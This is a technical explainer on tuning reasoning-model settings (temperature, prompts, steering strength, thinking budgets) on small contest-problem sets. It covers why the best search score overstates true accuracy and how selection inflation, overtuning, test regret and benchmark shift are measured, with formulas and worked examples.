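# Hyperparameter tuning on small reasoning sets: transfer to held-out benchmarks and detecting overfitting to the search set

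## What is tuned, on which problems, and where the result is reported

Hyperparameter tuning means trying several settings of a system, scoring each on a set of problems and keeping the best. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses, unlike the weights, which a model learns in training. A reasoning system is a language model that writes out long working before it answers a problem in mathematics, science or logic, together with whatever its builders have put around the model. Builders often tune such systems on a few dozen problems and then publish a score on a well-known benchmark.

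### The settings

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures make less likely tokens more probable. Above 0 the model can answer the same problem differently on each attempt, so builders often sample several answers and return the most common one, which makes the number of samples another setting. The thinking budget caps the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push its reasoning in some direction, and the steering strength is the number that multiplies the vector. Builders who fine-tune the model, training it further on a small set of examples, must also choose a learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights.

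The prompt and the scaffold are also settings, though they are not numbers. The prompt is the instruction text that precedes the problem, and the scaffold is the program that calls the model, compares its answers and determines whether to try again. A search over prompts or scaffolds, like a search over temperatures, ends with someone keeping the one that scored best. A configuration is one complete choice of all these settings.

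Parashar and Bhandarkar (2026), in *KACE*, built a mathematics system that combines most of them. It samples two answers and stops if they agree. If they differ, it samples three more and accepts a majority of two. If there is no such majority, it samples another five. The first two stages run at temperature 0.6 and the last at 0.8. On contest problems, the first stage has a limit of 6,000 output tokens and the later ones 12,000, and the later prompts also include short written lessons from a store of 132.

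These settings can change accuracy substantially. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and temperature alone moved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Top-p, which restricts the draw to the likeliest tokens, moved it by up to 8. Steering strength can lower accuracy by even more. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a small model solved 34.8% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, at a strength of −50 and 7.0% at +50. Thinking length also matters. In *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025), one model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 73.3% to 43.3% when a hard cap cut its average output from 13,660 tokens to 4,010.

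Temperature does not always matter much. On 120 puzzles in *Query Your Way Out* (2026), raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 took DeepSeek R1 from 6.7% to 8.3%, a difference of two puzzles, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 took Qwen3 from 11.7% to 10.8%, a difference of one. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that temperature also plays a smaller role in newer commercial models. For those models, the thinking budget is the more natural setting to tune. Budgets in that evaluation ranged from 12,000 tokens for some Claude 4.5 runs to 64,000 for GPT-5.2.

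### One ordinary search

Suppose a team wants better settings for a model that does poorly on competition mathematics. It draws 30 problems from old contest papers and chooses 20 configurations to test, say five temperatures combined with four prompts. One of the 20 is its current configuration. The team runs each configuration once on every problem. The current configuration solves 15 of the 30 problems and the best solves 18. The team then runs the best one on a published benchmark and reports the score.

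The 30 problems are the search set. The old configuration is the baseline configuration, against which the team measures any gain. The search budget is the number of attempts the search may make, calculated as configurations times problems times repeated runs, so here it is 20 × 30 × 1 = 600. A held-out set would consist of other problems from the same old papers that the team did not use to choose the configuration. A separate test suite is a different benchmark, such as a collection of olympiad or physics questions.

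The team cares about performance on all problems of the kind, and it can only compute performance on the ones it has. Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, put this formally for prompts. The aim is the prompt p with the lowest expected loss over all problems x with correct answers y, where the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The search sees only the average loss over n problems,

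f(p) = (1/n) × Σ loss(yᵢ, model's answer to xᵢ under p),

and it sees even that with some noise, because the model does not always answer the same way twice. The budget forces a trade as well. The same 600 attempts would cover 60 configurations on 10 problems each, which explores widely but scores each configuration badly, or 6 configurations on 100 problems, which scores well and explores little.

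Published searches follow the pattern closely but vary in where they report the final result. The problems usually come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Parashar and Bhandarkar split 90 older AIME problems into 45 for training and 45 for choosing settings, and reported results on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. *Adaptive-GEPA* (2026) halves the 2022–2024 problems in the same way and attempts each AIME 2025 problem five times. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) gave their prompt optimizer 58 problems from those years for training and 32 for selection, and also tested on AIME 2025. A later year of the same contest falls between a held-out set and a separate test suite. It has the same format and syllabus, but its problems are not a random draw from the same pool, and one year's exam may be harder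 than another's.

Other papers separate search problems from test problems more cleanly, or not at all. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) compared four candidate steering strengths on 500 problems matched to MATH-500 in difficulty level, and used a text check to confirm that none of them occurs in MATH-500. The search problems still turned out easier for the models than the test problems, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. *ThinkPilot* (2025) used the test sets only once, after all tuning had ended. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* swept steering strengths on all 500 problems of MATH-500, so the best accuracy in that sweep is a search score. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), the search and test problems partly overlap, because the final choice of which model layers to steer was based on the smallest subset of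 ProcessBench, one of the evaluation benchmarks.

In the textbook scheme, a training set is used to fit the model's weights, a validation or development set to make design decisions, and a test or evaluation set only for the final report. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) and *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (2024) both give essentially these definitions, by which the search set is a validation set. Usage is looser in practice. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* applies "validation sets" to data from which its method extracts steering vectors, which is closer to training. Mitra and Mahmud use their validation problems both to choose the prompt and, from the second round on, to supply feedback for rewriting it. Some authors swap the words and call the final check "validation". Because the names vary, it is safer to check whether a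 set's scores influenced the choice of configuration.

### Why the search sets are small

Five hundred problems would be better than 30, and for school-level mathematics they are easy to find. Hard problems with short, checkable answers are scarcer. Each year of AIME has two exams of 15 problems. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) pools four full years and half of a fifth to get 135 problems, then drops 53 that also occur in a public training set and two that occur in its validation data. Of the remaining 80, two come from 2022 and four from 2023. *GenSelect* (2025) gets 256 problems from two years by adding a second contest, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

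Each attempt is also long. In *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026), four unmodified models averaged between 11,200 and 16,800 tokens per AIME 2025 problem. At that rate, the 600 attempts of the example search would use roughly 7 to 10 million tokens.

One attempt per problem is not really enough either, because sampled answers vary. Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the same evaluation with 20 random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random draws) and saw scores vary by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, where each problem is worth 3.3 points. In *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted each AIME 2025 problem 780 times and struggled with two that the experimenters picked out, solving them only occasionally. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on benchmarks of this size. Ten seeds would mean 6,000 attempts in the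 example search, and a team with a fixed budget will be tempted to use fewer problems instead.

### How far a score can be off

The standard error of an accuracy is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on an unlimited supply of similar problems. For right-or-wrong marking, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of problems. With 30 problems and an accuracy of 50% this is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points. With 500 problems it is about 2.

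| Problems | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Standard error at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 5.5 points |
| 80 | 5.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 256 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the baseline's 15 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy from 32% to 68%. The formula assumes the problems are independent. If a search set contains several versions of one problem, its effective size is smaller than the number of problems. Miller found that correcting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark.

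Miller also splits the error into two parts, one from which problems happened to be in the set and the other from randomness in the sampled answers. Repeated runs shrink only the second. If the model's chance of success on a problem is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, making K attempts per problem instead of one multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by (1 + 2/K)/3. For 30 problems, the standard error falls from 9.1 points with one attempt each to 5.8 with ten, and no number of attempts brings it below 5.3.

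Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the variation between runs, but Miller advises against it. In his example, a true-or-false test with success chances spread evenly, temperature 0 makes success or failure certain on every problem. This triples the part of the variance that comes from the choice of problems and leaves the total variance for a single run unchanged. Temperature 0 is also a different configuration, which matters when temperature is one of the hyperparameters being tuned.

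### Comparing two configurations on the same problems

The team mainly wants to measure the gap between two configurations. If each ran on its own 30 problems, the errors would add and the standard error of the gap would be about 13 points. Running both on the same problems removes part of this error, because a hard set lowers both scores. This paired comparison needs no extra runs if the search already uses one search set throughout.

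In a paired comparison, the gap depends only on the discordant problems, which one configuration solves and the other does not. Suppose that the winner and the baseline both solve 12 of the 30 problems and both miss 9, that the winner alone solves 6, and that the baseline alone solves 3. The winner's 18 to 15 lead then comes from nine discordant problems, split six to three. If the two configurations were equally good, a given configuration would solve six or more of those nine about a quarter of the time.

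*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the variance of a paired gain on n fresh problems as (q − Δ²)/n, where q is the share of discordant problems and Δ is the true gain. With the observed values, q = 0.3 and Δ = 0.1, the standard error is 9.8 points for a gain of 10. If the winner had solved three more problems and lost none, q would be 0.1 and the standard error 5.5 points. A three-problem gain is therefore stronger evidence when fewer answers changed, but the number of changed answers can't be recovered from the two overall accuracies.

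In a search by Mitra and Mahmud, an optimizer rewrote a prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini. The new prompt solved two more of the 32 validation problems than the original, a rise of 6.2 percentage points. On AIME 2025, it solved three problems the original had missed but missed four the original had solved, for a net loss of one. With only seven of the 30 outcomes changing, this result cannot establish that the new prompt is worse, but it also shows no sign of the improvement seen in validation. On a legal classification task in the same study, between 13 and 17 of the 49 test answers changed, for a net difference of one.

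Under the assumptions of Miller's sample-size formula, it takes 969 problems to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five with a 5% false-alarm rate, even with the sampling noise removed. For 30 problems, the same formula gives a smallest detectable gap of about 34 points with one attempt per problem and about 19 with ten. Most of the differences between settings in a search are much smaller than that.

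The 18 in the example is also the highest of 20 noisy scores, and the highest tends to be too high. The team therefore needs to find out whether its choice carries over, meaning that the configuration that won on the 30 problems still beats the baseline on other problems from the same papers and on a different benchmark. It also needs a way to check this without relying on the 30 problems it used to choose the winner.

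## Four different things called a generalisation gap

A tuned configuration usually scores lower on new problems than it did in the search. People who work on tuning call this difference a generalization gap, overfitting or overtuning, but they do not always mean the same quantity. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, use "overtuning" to mean an over-optimistic search score. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reserve the word for a search that replaces a better configuration with a worse one. If the score is merely over-optimistic, a team can keep its configuration and measure it again, but if the search has replaced a better configuration, the team is using the wrong one.

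Selection inflation, overtuning and test regret all concern performance on problems from the same source as the search set, whereas shift loss arises only when the team moves to a different benchmark.

### One search, measured three ways

Schneider and colleagues work with error rates, so lower is better. Their term for the configuration with the lowest error so far on the search set is the incumbent. The team sees the incumbent's error on that set, called its search error. The incumbent's true error is its expected error on fresh problems from the same source, which a large held-out set can estimate.

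Suppose a search starts from the baseline A, replaces it with B and then replaces B with C:

| Incumbent | Search error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | 50% | 50% |
| B | 45% | 44% |
| C (final choice) | 40% | 47% |

A configuration replaces the incumbent only if its search error is lower, so the search error falls at every replacement, but the true error may stay the same or rise.

Selection inflation is the chosen configuration's true error minus its search error, here 47 − 40 = 7 points. C's accuracy was 60% in the search and would be 53% on fresh problems. Schneider and colleagues call this meta-overfitting.

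Overtuning compares true errors only. At step t of the search it is

true error of the current incumbent − lowest true error of any incumbent up to step t.

For C this gives 47 − 44 = 3 points. If the team had stopped at B, it would have had a better configuration despite the worse search score. Relative overtuning divides the 3 points by the largest true improvement any incumbent made over the starting point, which is 50 − 44 = 6. The result is 0.5, so the search lost half of the improvement it had already found. A value of 1 means the final choice is no better than the starting point, and a value above 1 means it is worse. If C had a true error of 52%, relative overtuning would be 8/6, or about 1.3.

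Test regret widens the comparison to every configuration the search tried. Suppose that after B the search also tried D, which had a search error of 48% and a true error of 42%. D never became the incumbent, because B's search error was lower, at 45%. Overtuning is still 3 points, but test regret is 47 − 42 = 5. Stopping earlier could have avoided the 3 points of overtuning, but only better measurement would have avoided all 5, since D did not look good in the search results. An oracle version of test regret compares C with the best configuration in the whole search space, tried or not, but it normally can't be computed.

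Schröder and colleagues measured regret directly by scoring every configuration on a very large test set as well as on the validation set. Their main example was a classification task with 500 validation records and about 47,000 test records, on which they ran the search 100 times with 250 configurations each time. On average, the best configuration tried in a search did better on the test set than the one selected. After a certain point, the validation score kept rising but the test score did not.

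In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measure a quantity that is easy to confuse with selection inflation. From the same pool of trained models, they choose one by its test score and another by its validation score, then subtract the second model's test score from the first's. The difference is never negative, because the first model has the highest test score in the pool. It compares two configurations on one set of problems, whereas selection inflation compares two measurements of one configuration. If the validation and test sets are equally large, the two quantities agree on average, because both ways of choosing are then equally good on fresh data, but they can differ in any single run.

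### A wrong score and a wrong choice

A search can choose the better configuration even when its scores are inflated. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, one configuration has a search error of 30% and a true error of 40%, and its replacement has a search error of 20% and a true error of 35%. The inflation grows from 10 points to 15, yet overtuning is zero because the replacement has the lower true error. If every configuration's score were too good by the same amount, the ranking would be perfect and the search could not overtune.

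The reverse also happens. Suppose an incumbent was unlucky on the search set, with a search error of 45% and a true error of 40%, and a configuration whose search error and true error are both 43% replaces it. The final score is exactly right, but the chosen configuration is 3 points worse than the one it replaced. Schneider and colleagues prove that overtuning requires a wrong score for either the current incumbent or, as in this example, an earlier one. If both search errors equalled the true errors, the configuration with the lower search error would also have the lower true error, and the replacement would be an improvement.

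Inflation and test regret have moved in opposite directions in real searches. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed searches that tuned classifiers on small tables of data. Some of these searches drew a new split into training and validation data for every configuration, instead of keeping one split throughout. When each configuration was evaluated on a single split and scored by ROC AUC (a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones), redrawing the split raised inflation by about 0.055 and lowered test regret by about 0.006, so the winning configuration was slightly better even though its validation score was much less trustworthy.

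On this basis Schneider and colleagues argue that inflation is not the central concern in tuning, since a search uses its scores only to rank configurations. That is reasonable for someone who only wants the best configuration. A team that publishes the score, or that must decide whether a 3-point gain justifies five times as many samples per problem, also needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

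A team that scores only the baseline and the final choice on held-out problems can measure inflation but not overtuning or regret. To measure those, it must also score the earlier incumbents, or every configuration, on the held-out problems. If it then switches to whichever configuration did best there, the held-out problems have become a second search set.

A search can have low overtuning and still perform poorly. Schneider and colleagues compare two protocols. The first tries one configuration, so it cannot overtune, and ends with a true error of 35%. The second tries ten and overtunes, replacing an incumbent at 20% with one at 22%, but its final error is 13 points lower.

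### How often searches overtune

To see how common overtuning is, Schneider and colleagues collected the records of seven published tuning studies that had logged both validation and test performance. The studies tuned neural networks, gradient-boosted trees and other standard methods, mostly on tabular data, using random search or a fixed grid. Each run tried from about 29 to 62,208 configurations. A run means one learning algorithm on one data set, with one metric, one evaluation protocol and, where there were several, one random seed. For each run they computed the relative overtuning of the final incumbent.

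Overtuning was zero in about 60% of runs, below 0.1 in 70%, and above 1 in about 10%. A value above 1 means the search ended with a configuration worse than the first one it tried.

These shares leave out about 38.5% of runs. Relative overtuning is unstable when the best improvement over the starting configuration is close to zero, so Schneider and colleagues dropped every run in which that improvement was below 0.001, a tenth of a point of accuracy. The percentages appear to describe the remaining 61.5%, in which case the 10% they counted as severe is roughly 6% of all runs. The exclusion also removes some runs in which the search did harm. If the first configuration was truly the best incumbent and the search moved away from it, the improvement is zero and the run is dropped, even though the search made the result worse. The 10% is best read as the rate among searches in which tuning could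 improve meaningfully on the starting configuration.

Overtuning also varied widely between studies. FCNet, which tuned small neural networks on four regression data sets, had almost none. TabRepo, with 175 data sets, and the study that redrew its splits each had overtuning in more than half of their runs and severe overtuning in more than 15%. Some studies contributed many more runs than others, so the pooled figures depend heavily on the largest studies.

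Schneider and colleagues also modelled what makes overtuning more likely, using 14,400 random searches from the study with redrawn splits. Each of these searches used a single fixed set of splits. The odds of overtuning with 5,000 examples were about half the odds with 500. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off later in the search, and averaging over several splits lowered the odds.

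All of this evidence comes from ordinary machine-learning tasks, in which the settings mostly control how a model trains, so the 60% and 10% can't be assumed to hold for reasoning tests. The smallest validation sets in the study with redrawn splits held 100 examples, while the example search used 30 contest problems, so on size alone one would expect the example search to overtune more. But the settings of a reasoning system may differ less in their true effect than those of a neural network trained from scratch, which would make a wrong choice more likely but less harmful.

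The closest measurement on language models is a bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (Agbaria, 2026). Agbaria ran 480 searches over learning rate, batch size and four other training settings, each trying 30 configurations. The four models had between 2 and 33 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and both tasks had only two possible answers. On a sentiment task with 8,980 validation examples, the final inflation averaged 0.2 points and overtuning about 0.04. Both were larger on a reading task with 1,257 validation examples, at about 0.9 and 0.28 points. Overtuning was between a fifth and a third of the inflation in both tasks.

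### What is lost on a different benchmark

Now suppose the team takes its chosen configuration to a separate test suite. Let S be the configuration's accuracy on the search set, P its expected accuracy on fresh problems from the same source, and Q its expected accuracy on the other suite. Adding and subtracting P gives

S − Q = (S − P) + (P − Q).

S − P is selection inflation. P − Q is the change from moving to a different kind of problem, and it would exist even without tuning.

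The same step works for gains. Write S₀, P₀ and Q₀ for the baseline's three accuracies. The part of the measured gain that disappears on the other suite is

(S − S₀) − (Q − Q₀) = [(S − S₀) − (P − P₀)] + [(P − P₀) − (Q − Q₀)].

The left bracket is the overstatement of the gain. Hu and Tang rearrange it as (S − P) − (S₀ − P₀), the final configuration's inflation minus the starting configuration's. The right bracket is the shift loss.

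| | Search set | Fresh problems, same source | Other suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned configuration | 60% | 54% | 41% |
| Baseline | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Gain | 10 points | 6 points | 3 points |

In this invented case, the tuned configuration's score falls by 19 points, of which 6 are inflation and 13 come from the change of suite. Most of those 13 points reflect a harder suite rather than a failure to transfer, since the change also lowers the baseline's score by 10 points. The gain over the baseline falls by 7 points, from 10 to 3, of which 4 are overstatement and 3 are shift loss.

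The baseline's inflation here is 2 points. If someone fixed the baseline before seeing the search set, its inflation averages zero over many search sets, but on any one set of 30 problems it can easily be several points in either direction. A lucky baseline makes the measured gain look smaller, and an unlucky one makes it look larger. If the baseline came from earlier tuning on the same problems, its inflation will tend to be positive.

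An easy suite can hide these gaps. Suppose the tuned configuration scores 75% on the other suite and the baseline 74%, with the other numbers unchanged. A reader who compares the tuned configuration's 60% on the search set with its 75% on the other suite will conclude that it transfers very well. But its inflation is still 6 points, and its gain over the baseline has shrunk from 10 points to 1. Judging transfer also requires the baseline's score on the same suite.

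Shift loss can also be negative, when a configuration helps more on the new suite than at the source. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports something similar for image classifiers, using new test sets collected as closely as possible to the way the originals were. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. But a one-point lead of one classifier over another on the old test set corresponded to a lead of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

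Recht and colleagues divided the drop in accuracy in the same way, into an adaptivity gap (S − P) and a distribution gap (P − Q), and added a third term for sampling error, because a finite test set measures Q only approximately. With 10,000 new images, this error was at most about 1 point either way. With 30 problems it is much larger, and it could account for all of a difference of several points between two suites. They could not separate the first two terms for any single classifier, because they had no fresh sample from exactly the original source, so they compared many classifiers and concluded that the new images were slightly harder. A team tuning its own system can estimate P directly if it collects one larger pool of problems, splits it at random and leaves one part out of the search. A later year's AIME does not give a direct estimate of P, because its problems are not a random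 part of the same pool.

A model may have seen benchmark problems or their answers during training, which can raise the scores of all its configurations, including the baseline. This effect is separate from selection inflation. When the search set and the held-out set come from the same exposed pool, exposure raises S and P alike, so the difference between them does not reveal it. It appears in P − Q if the other suite is newer than the model's training data, but there it can be mistaken for a change in difficulty. Exposure cancels out of the gain if it helps the tuned configuration and the baseline equally, but it may not. A model that remembers an answer needs little reasoning to reach it, so a search on remembered problems could favour a thinking budget that is too small for new ones. Researchers estimate exposure by rewriting the problems with different names or numbers.

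### This winner, or this way of tuning

P is the expected score of one particular configuration, the one that this search happened to return. Another draw of 30 problems might have returned a different one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, therefore distinguish asking which candidate looked best on the problems used in the search from asking what to expect if someone reruns the same tuner with the same budget and deploys whatever it returns. They write the answer to the second question as

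θ(B) = E[ μ(W, â(B; D)) ],

where D is the search set, â(B; D) is the configuration that the tuner returns after spending budget B on D, and μ is that configuration's average score on a new problem W. The average E runs over the draw of the search set, the tuner's own randomness and the new problem. For a fixed baseline no search takes place, so θ is simply the baseline's expected score.

Suppose three teams run the same search on three different draws of 30 problems, and their winning configurations have true accuracies of 54%, 47% and 52%. If the first team plans to deploy its winner, the relevant number is 54%, which it can estimate on held-out problems. Someone deciding whether to use the same optimizer on another task, or whether to double its budget, needs the average over many such searches, for which 51% is a rough estimate. A single search provides only one sample for estimating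 that average, however carefully its winner is scored on held-out problems. It can support a claim that the winning prompt is better than the default, but it is weak evidence that the optimizer that wrote it works.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of target matters on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They tuned eleven open-weight models with two tuners at four budgets, kept a shortlist of candidates from each search, and compared several ways of reporting a score from a separate pool of questions. The best candidate's score on that pool was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on subject and tuner. For law questions tuned with random search, using that score correctly showed whether tuning beat the default in only 15 of 44 cases.

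"Too high" here depends on the reference. Zhang and colleagues compared every method with a rule that deploys a candidate at random, favouring those with higher scores. At their setting, a candidate 10 points better than another is only about 10% more likely to be picked, so the reference is close to the plain average of the shortlist, and picking the best candidate should beat it. One of their comparison methods avoids selection inflation by repeatedly choosing the winner on half of the pool and scoring it on the other half, and it still came out 0.1 to 2.3 points above the reference. The gap between this method and the best-score report, 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of subject and tuner, is a better estimate of the inflation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures mix estimation error with differences between reporting rules. The tuned-versus-default verdicts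 have the same weakness, since some of the "wrong" ones may be right for a team that would deploy the top candidate.

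## Why the best score in a search is too high

The amount of luck in the example winner's score of 18 out of 30 depends on how noisy each score is, how similarly the 20 configurations behave, and how much their true quality differs.

For a configuration fixed in advance, such as the baseline, the error in the search score averages zero over many search sets. But the team picks the configuration with the highest score, and a configuration is more likely to score highest when its error is positive, so the winner's error averages more than zero.

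This effect is often called the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described it for business decisions, where a manager who always picks the project with the highest estimated value will on average be disappointed by the result. In machine learning, Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argued that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as lack of bias. Schneider and colleagues note that in Cawley and Talbot's experiments on synthetic data, validation performance could improve while test performance got worse, though the evidence on real data was limited.

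Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) proves that the winning configuration's score is, on average, at least as high as its true accuracy. The winner's score is at least that of the truly best configuration, and its true accuracy is at most that of the truly best configuration. The winner's inflation, meaning its score minus its true accuracy, is therefore at least the truly best configuration's score minus that configuration's true accuracy. This difference averages zero because the scores are unbiased and which configuration is truly best does not depend on the search set. The proof needs no other assumption about the scores, but it does not give the size of the inflation.

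### Twenty equally good configurations

Suppose all 20 configurations have a true accuracy of 50%. With 30 problems, each score has a standard error of 9.1 points. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the chance that all 20 configurations would score below 50% would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. At least one configuration will almost certainly score above its true accuracy, and the search will choose the one with the highest score.

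Write κ_K for the average of the largest of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If each score has noise e, the best of K equally good configurations scores on average

κ_K × e

above its true accuracy. For K = 20, κ is about 1.87, so the winner would look 1.87 × 9.1 ≈ 17 points too good. A team would report about 67% for a configuration that solves half of all such problems.

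In practice, the errors of different configurations are not independent. If they were, two configurations with 50% accuracy would disagree on half the problems, one right and the other wrong, but a model mostly solves the same problems at temperature 0.6 as at 0.7. Smith and Winkler show why this matters with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the chosen option's estimate is too high just as often. If the estimates always err together, both are too high half the time and both too low half the time, so choosing between them adds no bias.

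Now suppose that any two of the 20 configurations differ on only 10% of problems, with each solving 5% that the other misses. Hu and Tang's formula for a paired gain gives their difference a variance of 0.1 per problem, or 0.05 from each configuration. Over 30 problems, the standard error specific to each configuration is √(0.05/30), or 4.1 points, so the expected inflation of the best score is 1.87 × 4.1 ≈ 7.6 points.

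| Configurations tried | κ | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, any two differ on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 9.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 14.0 points | 6.3 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 16.1 points | 7.2 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 17.0 points | 7.6 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 20.5 points | 9.2 points |

All 20 configurations share the rest of the 9.1-point error, about 8 points in a typical search. This shared error does not change which configuration scores highest, and it cancels out in a paired comparison with the baseline.

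Hu and Tang ran one prompt repeatedly on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a small model at temperature 0. Up to 9.8% of the results changed between runs, probably because the server grouped its requests differently each time. On their other tasks, at most 1.5% changed. At the GSM8K rate, the best of 20 identical copies of a prompt, each scored on 30 problems, would score more than 7 percentage points too high.

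In the example search, the winner and the baseline got different results on 9 of the 30 problems. If every pair of configurations differed that much, the best of 20 equally good configurations would beat the baseline by 13 points on average. The team measured a gain of 10 points, which is less than expected from luck alone.

### The effect with real scores

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the winner's curse with a real language model. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in eight configurations that varied the temperature (0 or 0.7), the number of worked examples in the prompt (zero or five), and whether the model reasoned step by step. They scored all eight on every question in their pools from four benchmarks and treated these scores as the true accuracies. Then they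 simulated small searches by drawing questions at random, 20,000 times for each condition.

When all eight configurations were scored on the same 64 MMLU-Pro questions, the winner's score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each configuration had its own 8 questions, the gap was 18.9 points. Selection inflation is instead the gap between the winner's score and the winner's own true accuracy. *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines both measures for A/B tests and notes that they suit different questions. The winner's true accuracy was below the best configuration's by 0.4 points with shared questions and 2.5 points with separate ones, so selection inflation was about 3.5 and 21.4 points. On MATH-500, the same calculation gives 2.1 and 15.1 points.

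Both conditions used 64 questions in total, but the shared condition ran the model eight times as often. Eight times as many questions per configuration would by itself cut the noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, but the inflation fell by a factor of 6. The rest of the reduction comes from errors the configurations share and from real differences between them, which show up more clearly with less noise.

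In the shared condition, the normal curve predicted 3.05 points on MMLU-Pro, where Viakhirev and colleagues measured 3.09, and it matched their 1.19 on MATH-500. It overstated the effect on very small question sets, especially when the configurations were close to 100% accuracy and luck could not raise their scores much. They also tried 60 AIME problems but dropped them because four of the eight configurations solved none. Their results therefore do not cover problems that are very hard for the model, which are common in contest sets.

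### When the configurations really differ

Usually some configurations are better than others. Let s be the spread (standard deviation) of their true accuracies, and let e now be only the part of the error that the configurations do not share. The measured scores then have a spread of √(s² + e²), and the winner's measured lead over the average configuration is about κ_K times that spread.

Only part of that lead is real. The expected fraction is the shrinkage factor

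h² = s² / (s² + e²).

Suppose the 20 configurations have a true spread of 3 points and, as before, any two differ on about 10% of problems, so e = 4.1. The measured scores then have a spread of √(9 + 16.7) ≈ 5.1 points, and the winner's measured lead is about 1.87 × 5.1 ≈ 9.5 points. The shrinkage factor is 9/25.7 ≈ 0.35, so the winner's true lead is about 3.3 points, and the measured lead overstates it by about 6.1 points.

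| True spread of the configurations | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.6 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 3 points | 9.5 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| 10 points | 20.2 | 17.3 | 2.9 |

As the real differences grow, the measured lead gets larger but the overstatement gets smaller, because the winner is more often a configuration that is actually better. Smith and Winkler saw the same pattern with three options. When the options were equally good, the expected disappointment was 0.85 standard deviations of the noise, and each option won 33% of the time. When neighbouring options differed by one standard deviation, the disappointment fell to 0.54 and the best option won 73% of the time. With a difference of two, the figures were 0.21 and 92%. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation error in their original article, which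 had given disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05 for the two unequal cases.

The shrinkage factor also gives a rough correction for a single search. If the team had no reason beforehand to think its baseline better or worse than the other 19, its best estimate of the true gain is the measured gain times h². With h² = 0.35, the 10-point gain becomes 3.5 points. If any two configurations differ on 30% of problems, e is 7.1 points, h² falls to 0.15 and the estimate is 1.5 points. The correction does not change which configuration to choose, since it shrinks every lead by the same factor. The team does not know s, but can estimate it from the problem-by-problem results of its own search.

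Animal breeders use the same formula. If a breeder selects animals that exceed the herd average by some amount, the offspring exceed it by only a fraction, the heritability. Hu and Tang apply this idea to systems that repeatedly propose changes to a prompt and keep the best. In their model, the measured gain of candidate k over the current prompt is

measured gain = true gain + c + η_k.

The true gains vary from candidate to candidate with spread s. The term η_k is the candidate's own error, with spread e. The term c is an error shared by all the candidates, because they all compete with the same current prompt, which may have been lucky or unlucky on those problems. The best-scoring candidate's gain is then too high by an average of

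(1 − h²) × κ_K × √(s² + e²) + the average of c.

On problems that were not used in earlier choices, c averages zero, and the formula gives the 6.1 points above. Hu and Tang write h_w² for this shrinkage factor and use h² for a version in which the noise includes c.

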